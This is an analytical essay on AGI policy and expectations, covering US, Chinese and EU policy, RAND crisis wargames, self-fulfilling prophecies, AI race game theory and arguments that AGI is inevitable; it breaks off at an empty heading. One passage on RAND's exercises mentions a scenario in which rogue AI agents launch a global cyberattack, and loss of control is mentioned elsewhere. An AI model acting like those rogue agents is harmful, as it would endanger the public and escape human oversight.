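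The order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing statutory definition, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, although Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes email spam filters.

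On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), he didn't say what powers the task force would have.

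Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" two months later. Trump defended the new term but added that "sometimes it might be too super". That comment and the task force suggest that he had begun to take some of the risks seriously. The renaming is poor evidence that his government expects superintelligence, because the government uses the word for systems it already has.

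### China and Europe

Kyle Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than achieve AGI. Both a 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative have this purpose. Policymakers also have practical reasons to compete this way. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and AGI.

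Other analysts see more Chinese interest in AGI. SCSP (2025), an American think tank, identified at least two national programmes that openly aim at AGI, both in Beijing, when the United States had none by that name. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI therefore describes DeepSeek better than Chinese policy as a whole.

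The USCC has since paid more attention to how China applies AI. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese manufacturers gain valuable data by using AI, and that open models reduce the compute they need to use it. If so, China might gain an industrial advantage even if controls on training compute kept it from building the most capable model.

The European Union's AI Act also doesn't use the term AGI. It regulates "general-purpose" models, with stricter duties for those that pose systemic risks. It presumes such risks when training takes more than 10^25 calculations, so regulators can apply the rule without deciding whether a model is AGI. But it may leave a gap around AI that companies use for their own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Chan and colleagues, who include the EU's code of practice in their review, find that existing reporting rules either don't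 adequately cover this use or don't say which measurements companies must report.

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as previously expected. She didn't say what would count as human reasoning, so nobody can check whether the prediction came true.

| Policy | Is AGI named? | Main aim |
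|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation, 2024 | Yes, with a definition | Acquire AGI first |
| US chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | Not among the stated reasons, but AGI strengthens the case for them | Limit China's military and surveillance technology |
| AI Action Plan summary, 2025 | No | Have the largest AI ecosystem |
| US renaming order, 2026 | It names superintelligence but means ordinary AI | Change official vocabulary |
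| China's AI Plus | Not the goal, according to Kyle Chan | Apply AI across the economy |
| EU AI Act | No | Regulate general-purpose models by risk |

### RAND's exercises

RAND has been rehearsing what officials might do if AGI seemed to arrive. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine crises. Participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions, with 119 participants in total, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI.

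*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to AGI forecasts, which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for government support. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action to the president.

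The recommendations depended heavily on what participants already believed.

| Participant's view | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The first country to reach AGI gains a major advantage | Act aggressively, bypassing the government's normal processes |
| Falling behind China matters more than threats to humanity | Counter China's progress or speed up America's |
| The safety risks matter more | Seek an understanding with China, even at the cost of some of America's lead |

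Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Someone who imagines a system that can quickly redesign itself might want an answer within days, while someone who imagines software that can do most office jobs could reasonably allow months, since employers would still have to adopt it. Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation. They also wanted the government to be able to check the company's claim, which would be useful under any definition.

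The six sessions show that officials can hear the same news and give opposite advice because they mean different things by AGI. They can't show what a real government would do, and they aren't evidence that AGI is coming, because RAND wrote AGI into the scenario. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a similar day of scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

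### Preparing for AGI that may not come

A common argument for preparing holds that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that they can use anyway. (AI models drafted most of this RAND study, so systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped to write advice on preparing for their successors. Sarma and colleagues checked and revised the drafts.)

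The argument is easier to examine with numbers. Preparation breaks even when the chance of AGI is:

p = (C − U) / (e × L)

C is the cost of preparing, U is what the preparation is worth without AGI, L is the loss if AGI goes badly, and e is the share of that loss the preparation prevents. This calculation is much like an investor's break-even analysis, except that it concerns a possible disaster instead of a possible gain. The examples below use invented costs and assume that each measure prevents 5% of the loss.

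| Measure | Cost | Value without AGI | Break-even chance if the loss is $1 trillion | Break-even chance if the loss is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratories with other uses | $10 billion | $8 billion | 4% | 0.4% |
| Testing laboratories with no other use | $10 billion | Nothing | 20% | 2% |
| Strict rules that delay useful products | $100 billion | Nothing | Never worthwhile | 20% |

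The first row shows why advocates stress measures with other uses, which can be worthwhile even to someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely. But this calculation, like the investor's, can justify almost any spending if the imagined stakes are large enough, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

Preparing for AGI can also do harm that is hard to see. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from start-ups, discourage open-source work and delay defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted because of them. Preparation may also come too late, since a laboratory that takes five years to build won't help if AGI arrives in two. The shortest timelines therefore favour quick measures, such as writing an emergency plan, over large new institutions.

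### What pays on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from policies that make sense only if it arrives on a particular timeline. The table applies their distinction to measures from several sources.

| Measure | When it makes sense | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI models | Any timeline | Existing models already need testing |
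| Talks with China about AI | Any timeline | Accidents and misunderstandings don't require AGI |
| Better medical countermeasures | Any timeline | They also help against natural outbreaks |
| Capacity to retrain and support unemployed workers | Any timeline | It helps in any downturn and takes years to build |
| Reports on how much AI research companies have automated | Any timeline, but most valuable if AGI is near | They could give early warning of an intelligence explosion |
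| Plans to pause particular AI research workloads | Mainly if AGI is near | They are cheap to prepare, but costly to use without good reason |
| A crash programme to build AGI | Only if AGI is near and being first matters | Most of the money would go on a single goal |
| Waiting for job losses before changing labour policy | Only if change is slow | Workers could lose their jobs faster than programmes could help |

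Sarma and colleagues also favour continued investment in computing infrastructure whatever the timeline. That seems right for modest research facilities but not for the largest data centres, which depend on demand arriving before their chips are out of date.

Governments also need to know when to act. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on AI's demonstrated capabilities, even before the technology is sold, and adjust labour policy as productivity and employment change. They are wary of thresholds that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, and tests designed to last for years have become too easy for it, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Chan and colleagues worry more that AI would advance too quickly for normal policymaking during an intelligence explosion, so they want governments to prepare emergency plans and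 legal safeguards in advance.

### Does AGI distort security policy?

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and argues that it inflates threats. Earlier warnings of catastrophic cyberwar did the same, drawing security experts' attention away from everyday espionage. Many people also gain from the exaggeration. AI companies may welcome safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and defence contractors can sell more if officials fear a Chinese victory.

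In Lindsay's view, AGI distracts officials from the ordinary problems of using AI in war. Commanders may trust automated systems too much and start a war they expect to win quickly, or officers may rely on AI so much that their own judgement deteriorates. The collapse of an AI investment bubble could do more damage to global security than any intelligence explosion.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, partly because machines don't care about anything. This objection is weak under most definitions of AGI, which require good work but not commitment. Lindsay also uses a demanding definition, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. But Lindsay's warning about threat inflation doesn't depend on this forecast, since people can exaggerate a real danger for profit. Lindsay has good evidence of the incentives to exaggerate, but none that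 AGI talk distorted a particular budget or military decision.

People who favor preparing for AGI reply that governments routinely plan for events they can't predict. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and security experts discussed "no regrets" actions against misuse and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could pose serious risks, even though timelines were uncertain and the concept of AGI was contested.

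This argument is a good defence of the measures that make sense on any timeline, many of which also address the ordinary problems that worry Lindsay. For instance, a government that can test AI models properly is less likely to trust a bad targeting system. The argument is a much weaker defence of the USCC's proposal, because a crash programme to be the first to reach AGI commits money to one forecast and could provoke the rivalry it was meant to win.

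## Can expecting AGI help to bring it about?

A country that starts a crash programme because it fears losing a race may give its rival a reason to race. The fear then looks justified, but only because the country acted on it. Similarly, investors fund the research that might produce AGI because they expect it to arrive.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his example, two dozen factory workers queue at a healthy bank in 1932 on a day when they would normally be at work. Other depositors hear that the bank is failing and rush to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so within two days the rumour is true. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

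People have to build AGI, so their beliefs about it can affect whether it is built. But those beliefs don't change whether a particular design works.

Many forecasts influence people without making themselves true. A hurricane warning can empty a town, but it doesn't change the storm's path. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for a belief to count as self-fulfilling. First, a different belief would have led to a different outcome that matched it. Second, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened and think they had simply been right from the start. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the drivers know that's why they do it.

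Belief in AGI at least partly meets the first condition. If investors had been certain in 2019 that AGI was impossible, OpenAI would have struggled to raise money, and AI would presumably have improved more slowly. The second condition is more doubtful, since Sam Altman knows that OpenAI needs money to build AGI. Outsiders are more likely to see models improve on schedule and forget that the schedule depends on how much people spend.

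Even bank runs are less powerful than the story suggests. Biggs reports that runs in the United States could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but finds little evidence that runs often destroyed such banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for the story, the banks that failed were already in a different condition from those that survived. An experiment with music downloads had a similar result. When researchers reversed the popularity rankings, listeners followed the false rankings, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up.

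### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, describes how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Somebody claims that the technology could do something valuable. If enough people take the claim seriously, it becomes an agenda, with funding programmes, conferences and target dates. Researchers who accept the money then have to deliver, and their competitors have to keep up. In research on membranes for filtering liquids and gases, for example, companies kept asking what Shell and the Japanese were planning. They worried more about missing out than about any particular problem that membranes might solve. One person in the field even took an academic's interest in its history as a sign that membranes were important.

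OpenAI has followed much the same path. AGI was a promise in its 2018 charter. It became an agenda when the company set dates for an automated researcher, and it is now close to a requirement, because OpenAI has agreed to buy more computing than it can pay for unless AI becomes much more useful. Barkett (2026) explains in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that promises of this kind bring in money, talent and legitimacy. Barkett accepts that a sceptic could read essays by AI executives as ordinary signals to investors, but thinks the essays also help to establish the executives as the people entitled to say what the future will be.

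In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues that careful investors act on promises nobody can check because they often have no better option. Nobody can calculate the odds of something that has never existed, so people imagine a future and act as if it were going to happen. Beckert calls these imagined futures "fictional expectations", though they may turn out to be true. The business plan for a new bakery, for example, describes customers it doesn't have yet.

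Belsunces Gonçalves extends this idea to AGI. Stories about AGI appear in technical papers and company documents, so people mistake them for technical knowledge. The *Deep Hype* paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the stories going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Warnings of catastrophe also keep the stories going, because they make the technology sound powerful and its makers indispensable.

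The paper explains well how a vague promise survives disappointment. But it asserts that AGI isn't technically feasible without showing why, and also says that such fictions help to bring new technologies into existence. Both can't be true of AGI, because belief can only help to create something that is feasible. If AGI is infeasible, the money spent on it is wasted whatever anybody believes, and the result is a bubble.

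This can happen without anyone lying. Biggs imagines several homeopaths who sell equally useless remedies. Patients feel better when they have confidence in the treatment, and the most enthusiastic homeopaths inspire the most confidence. Over time, the sincere homeopaths prosper and the cautious ones go out of business. If investors and recruits favour founders with strong convictions, those founders' AI companies would likewise outlast those of more cautious founders.

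### Theories that change what they describe

The best-studied case of a theory that changed what it described comes from finance. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published work on how to price an option, a contract that lets someone buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Donald MacKenzie's history *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) recounts that prices on Chicago's new options exchange fitted the formula rather badly at first. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula, buying options that were cheaper than the listed price and selling those that were more expensive. Within a few years, market prices were close to the formula's. They moved away from it again after the stock market crash of October 1987.

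MacKenzie distinguishes several ways in which a theory can be "performative", meaning that people change the world by using it.

| Kind | What happens | Equivalent for an AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory | An executive puts the forecast in a presentation |
| Effective | Its use makes a difference | A company buys more chips because of the forecast |
| Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) | Its use makes the world more like the theory | AGI arrives nearer the predicted date |
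| Counterperformative | Its use makes the world less like the theory | Governments slow AI down, and AGI misses the date |

Portfolio insurance is the main example of a theory that undermined itself. This method of limiting losses was based on the same option theory and required investors to sell as prices fell. In October 1987 many of them tried to sell at once, which probably made the crash worse and so helped produce the kind of sudden price move that the theory assumed would not happen.

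Most evidence about AGI forecasts concerns the first two rows. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They don't estimate how much either effect would change when AGI arrives.

### What effort can and cannot do

A simple model separates what expectations can change from what they can't. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 units of effort.

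years until AGI = effort needed / effort per year

Suppose AGI takes 1,000 units of funding to build. People who think it is a century away see little reason to pay for it, so they spend 10 units a year and get it in a century. People who think it is five years away spend 200 units a year and get it in five. Each group turns out to be right and can cite the result as proof that it understood the technology.

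This is generous to the believers, because extra money adds less and less effort once the best researchers have jobs. If effort grows only with the square root of spending, 20 times as much money produces about 4.5 times as much effort, and the believers wait 22 years. They have brought AGI forward by 78 years, but their forecast was still badly wrong.

| Belief | Yearly spending | Wait if effort grows in step with spending | Wait if effort grows with its square root | Wait if the method cannot work |
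|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a century away | 10 | 100 years | 100 years | Forever |
| AGI is five years away | 200 | 5 years | 22 years | Forever |

As the last column shows, expecting a technology can change when it arrives, but only if the technology is possible.

Charles Ponzi's scheme shows that belief can hide the difference for months. In 1920 he promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, a plan so absurd that he never tried to carry it out. Biggs reports that Ponzi's agent had signed up seventeen investors by January. In July about twenty thousand people invested. Ponzi paid the early investors with the later ones' money, so for a few months the belief that his scheme paid high returns was accurate.

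Unlike Ponzi, an AI company really does the research, and failed research gives evidence about whether the method can work. Suppose both groups in the model start with a 50% chance that it can, and think that, if it can, the effort needed is equally likely to be anything up to 2,000 units. In the simple version, the believers have put in 1,000 units after five years. If they still have no AGI, they should lower their estimate to 33%. The doubters, who have put in only 50 units, should lower theirs only to 49%. Heavy spending is therefore also the quickest way to learn that a method fails, provided the people who spent the money are willing to lower their estimate.

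### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew a graph with five points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. The prediction proved quite accurate, and the industry then began to plan around the trend. In 1994 the American chipmakers' association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmap, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate research years ahead. According to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore grew comfortable with the name only as the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

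*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) gives a more commercial account. Moore used the law to sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps themselves.

But Moore's law may not have been a single prophecy to fulfil. Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks accurate partly because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, and a popular version uses 18 months. Over ten years, a chip would improve 1,024 times under the original rule, 32 times under the 1975 rule and about 100 times under the popular one. Moore's reasoning in 1975 was also partly mistaken. He expected a new type of memory chip to use up the gains from clever design by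 about 1980. That chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown he had predicted came almost immediately.

The chip industry coordinated around the rate of progress set by Moore's law, but the law looks accurate partly because it was revised. Chipmakers also knew that their own efforts kept the trend going. That makes Moore's law more like the convention of driving on the left than like a bank run, in which depositors may not realize they are causing the failure they fear. Chipmakers were also lucky that the physics allowed transistors to keep working as engineers made them smaller.

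AI companies have a partial equivalent in scaling laws, which they can use to estimate how much a larger training run will reduce a model's prediction error. But while a supplier in 1994 could find out roughly what the next generation of chips would require, nobody can write a similar specification for AGI, so a shared date does less to coordinate the work.

### Promises that money could not keep

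In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge, hold conversations and translate languages. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules, and designed machines to carry out many of these steps at once. The government spent roughly $400 million.

The project was very effective at starting a race. Britain responded with its Alvey programme, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. None of these programmes produced the thinking machines people had imagined. The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers, but ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones.

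Private companies were making a similar bet on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. One of the best known, XCON, checked orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation to make sure customers got compatible parts, and it reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. But each expert system worked only within a narrow subject, and its owners had to keep rewriting thousands of rules as their business changed. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs began to collapse in 1987.

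Expert systems had paying customers, grew fast and saved money, but they never came close to general intelligence. AI companies' revenue alone therefore doesn't show that their method will reach AGI. The technical parallel is weaker, because expert systems couldn't learn new subjects, whereas language models learn from data and have improved at many subjects at once.

The AI boom of the 1980s may even have delayed progress by drawing money and attention away from neural networks. Any delay was probably small, because computers at the time were far too slow to train anything like a modern language model. Even a believer with unlimited money in 1985 would first have had to pay for decades of chip development.

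### A race that begins with a belief

Expectations about other people can be more powerful than expectations about technology, because a rival can respond to what others expect of it. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race for AGI or hold back.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

The numbers show what a country gets from each combination. Both do best if both hold back, perhaps because they have time to make AGI safe. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other country races, the average payoffs are:

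race: 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q

hold back: 0q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q

Racing has a higher expected payoff than holding back once q, each country's estimate of the chance that the other will race, exceeds one third. At 20%, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both countries hold back and get 4. If a mistaken intelligence report raises each country's estimate to 40%, holding back is worth only 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. Each can then cite the other's programme as proof that the report was correct. Merton described the same pattern in 1948, when he wrote of two nations that believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's "defensive" preparations until the war comes.

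The result depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If that is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so beliefs about the rival no longer matter. People who think the first country with AGI will dominate the world are in effect assuming the higher payoff. Reassuring them about China's intentions wouldn't change their minds. They would need a reason to think racing alone gains a country less, or an agreement that both sides could enforce.

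The "missile gap" is the classic case of a race based on a false estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. Satellite photographs soon revealed that the United States was ahead. A September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true figure was probably about four.

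The United States nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union expanded its own force rapidly, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans, so the predicted gap appeared about a decade late. The false estimate does not fully explain the build-up. The American air force wanted the missiles anyway, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. But the case shows that a programme can continue after the mistake that helped to justify it has been corrected.

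Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has studied the same danger in AI. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking as if there were one, because the talk alone can discourage cooperation and careful work on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing towards superintelligence, and that American claims about such a race could help start one.

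Later events partly support him. Kyle Chan told Congress that American export controls had pushed China into a crash programme to make its own chips, the kind of response the race game predicts. But that programme concerns chips rather than AGI, and some Chinese interest in AGI has other origins. DeepSeek was already aiming at AGI when the American commission proposed its Manhattan Project, so the proposal can't have given the company that goal.

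### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A forecast of AGI could easily do this. Suppose believers in the effort model announce that AGI is five years away, and an alarmed government halts the work for three years. AGI then takes eight years. The forecasters were right about the technology, but their warning delayed AGI past the date they predicted, a result some of them would welcome.

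A warning can also prevent a race. Suppose people come to believe that a country racing alone would probably lose control of its AGI, so that racing alone is worth 1 instead of 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, racing is the better choice only when the chance that the rival races exceeds 60%. The belief that AGI will be very powerful can therefore encourage or discourage a race, depending on whether people think mainly of the prize or the danger.

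The early warnings seem to have encouraged AI companies more than they restrained them. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone, had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up its development. Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. The following month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company the same year.

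Frightening stories also spread well, which may help explain this. Audétat (2022) asks in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why pessimistic accounts of AI have done so well in the media, and treats promises as part of innovation. Someone who hears that a machine could take over the world learns that it might be both dangerous and worth owning. Still, a few years in which warnings failed to slow AI are weak evidence about what governments would do after a serious accident.

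### How much progress does money buy?

Belief in AGI can fulfil itself through investment only if investment produces progress. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI have measured most of what is needed to estimate this, at least up to about 2023. The compute used to train leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training them grew about 2.4-fold a year, so better and cheaper computing must account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Anson Ho and colleagues found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, which is another factor of 2.8 a year. Together these give:

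2.4 × 1.9 × 2.8 ≈ 13

Effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, therefore grew about 13-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about a third of that growth. The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase would have taken if budgets had grown more slowly and nothing else had changed.

| Yearly growth in training budgets | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
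|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold, as measured | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| 1.55-fold (half as fast on a logarithmic scale) | 8-fold | 3.3 years |
| None | 5-fold | 4.1 years |

With flat budgets, the same progress would have taken about 50% longer. This probably understates the effect of money, because researchers need salaries and chips to discover better methods, and chipmakers improve their products partly because AI companies buy so many of them. The figures also mostly describe pretraining, so they leave out much of the progress that came later from reinforcement learning.

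However, people can spend money on AI without believing in AGI. Belief probably mattered most before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when OpenAI had few customers to reassure its investors. Even then, Google had plenty of money and chips and had invented the transformer for machine translation. OpenAI's believers may have brought powerful language models forward by a few years, but probably not by decades. Since then, customers have given investors another reason to invest, so a loss of faith in AGI would probably slow progress without stopping it.

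## Is AGI inevitable?

If a loss of faith in AGI would only slow AI development, could anything stop it? People who call AGI inevitable usually reason like this:

1. AGI is physically possible.
2. Whoever builds it will gain an enormous amount of money or power.
3. Many companies and governments can try.
4. Nobody can stop all of them.
5. So somebody will build it.

It is hard to deny that AGI is possible under most definitions, because human brains already do what it would have to do. The rewards also look large enough to motivate companies to build it, since four companies expected to spend over $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. But a government that expected to lose control of its AGI would have much less reason to build it.

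For now, fewer organisations can try to build AGI than the argument suggests. Only a handful can afford the largest training runs, and most of them depend on the same suppliers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. More organisations should be able to try as costs fall. Suppose training an AGI would cost $10 billion in 2027, and better methods keep halving the compute needed every eight months, as they did up to about 2023. Five years later, it would cost about $55 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

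Whether anyone could stop them all depends on how closely their fates are linked. If n developers each have an independent chance p of building AGI, then:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. But a treaty, a war over Taiwan or a terrible accident could stop all ten at once. If there is a 30% chance of something like that, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 62%. The claim that nobody can stop everyone is the weakest of the premises, because it assumes developers are more independent than they are.

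Even if every premise is true, the conclusion includes no date, so it doesn't support a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. It also leaves open what kind of AGI people will build, who will own it and how carefully they will test it.

### How people make the claim

Barkett studied how AI companies make AGI sound inevitable by comparing two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* has about 10,000. The method, critical discourse analysis, involves reading closely for what a text includes, leaves out and takes for granted. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

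- The writer avoids the role of prophet, then makes sweeping prophecies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets before predicting that human lifespans could double.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but the admission doesn't change the optimistic forecast.
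- The company seems indispensable to the future described, although the writer hardly mentions it.

Altman also sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this makes a long series of bets, arguments and spending decisions sound like a fact of nature.

The analysis is more convincing for Altman than for Amodei. When Amodei writes about where humanity "was already headed", he means democracy and the rule of law, and he adds "if not inevitably". Even Altman lists "human will" among the things needed to reach the Intelligence Age. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anybody, and that imitation or shared market pressures may partly explain their similarity.

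The AI Now Institute focuses more on the claim's political effects. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. On this view, building more data centres is the best hope, because AGI might solve the problem. The institute also thinks that the line "if we don't build it, someone else will" gives governments an excuse not to deal with existing AI.

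Schmidt's argument shows how the prospect of AGI can affect a decision about power stations before anyone has built AGI. It is harder to know whether governments would have regulated AI more strictly without talk of AGI, and the institute offers little evidence on that.

### If it is coming anyway

Company leaders have used inevitability as a reason to build AGI themselves. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December.

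Anthropic, started by people who left OpenAI, gives a similar reason for existing. Lawfare quotes the company's statement that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. In January 2026, Amodei called the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Quartz. He argued that if democracies stopped developing it, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a ban.

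This argument is sensible if AGI is coming regardless and the new developer is more careful. But a new developer also affects how soon AGI comes. Amodei concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company can put more pressure on its rivals to adopt good safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Almost any founder can make the original argument about existing companies. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, and Anthropic's made it about less careful laboratories. With each new company, stopping any one of them would achieve a little less.

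Amodei doesn't treat his own company's role in building AI as inevitable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Technologies that people have held back

People have stopped or delayed other technologies that somebody wanted.

| Technology | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many countries banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Stopped so far, with no confirmed births |
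| Heritable gene editing | Many countries banned it, and China jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 | Slowed, after He's work led to three births |
| Experiments combining DNA from different species | Biologists paused some of them in 1974 and agreed on safety rules | Interrupted, then resumed under the rules |
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress ended funding in 1971, and regulators later banned supersonic civil flights over land | Slowed, then abandoned when Concorde retired in 2003 |
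| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspections | Stopped in some countries, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty limited who could have them, with inspections | Slowed, with nine nuclear-armed countries instead of the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s |

These cases disprove the claim that people always build whatever they can. However, people gave up little under the most successful bans. A cloned baby would bring its makers hardly any money or power, and supersonic airliners burned too much fuel to make much profit.

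Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments wanted them badly. Making them requires rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for, much as training a leading AI model requires advanced chips and huge data centres. But the treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, so it limited how many countries had nuclear weapons and could not prevent their invention. The claim that AGI is inevitable requires only that one developer build it. In no case in the table did people prevent the first example of something that powerful states thought would decide wars.

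### OpenAI's two pauses

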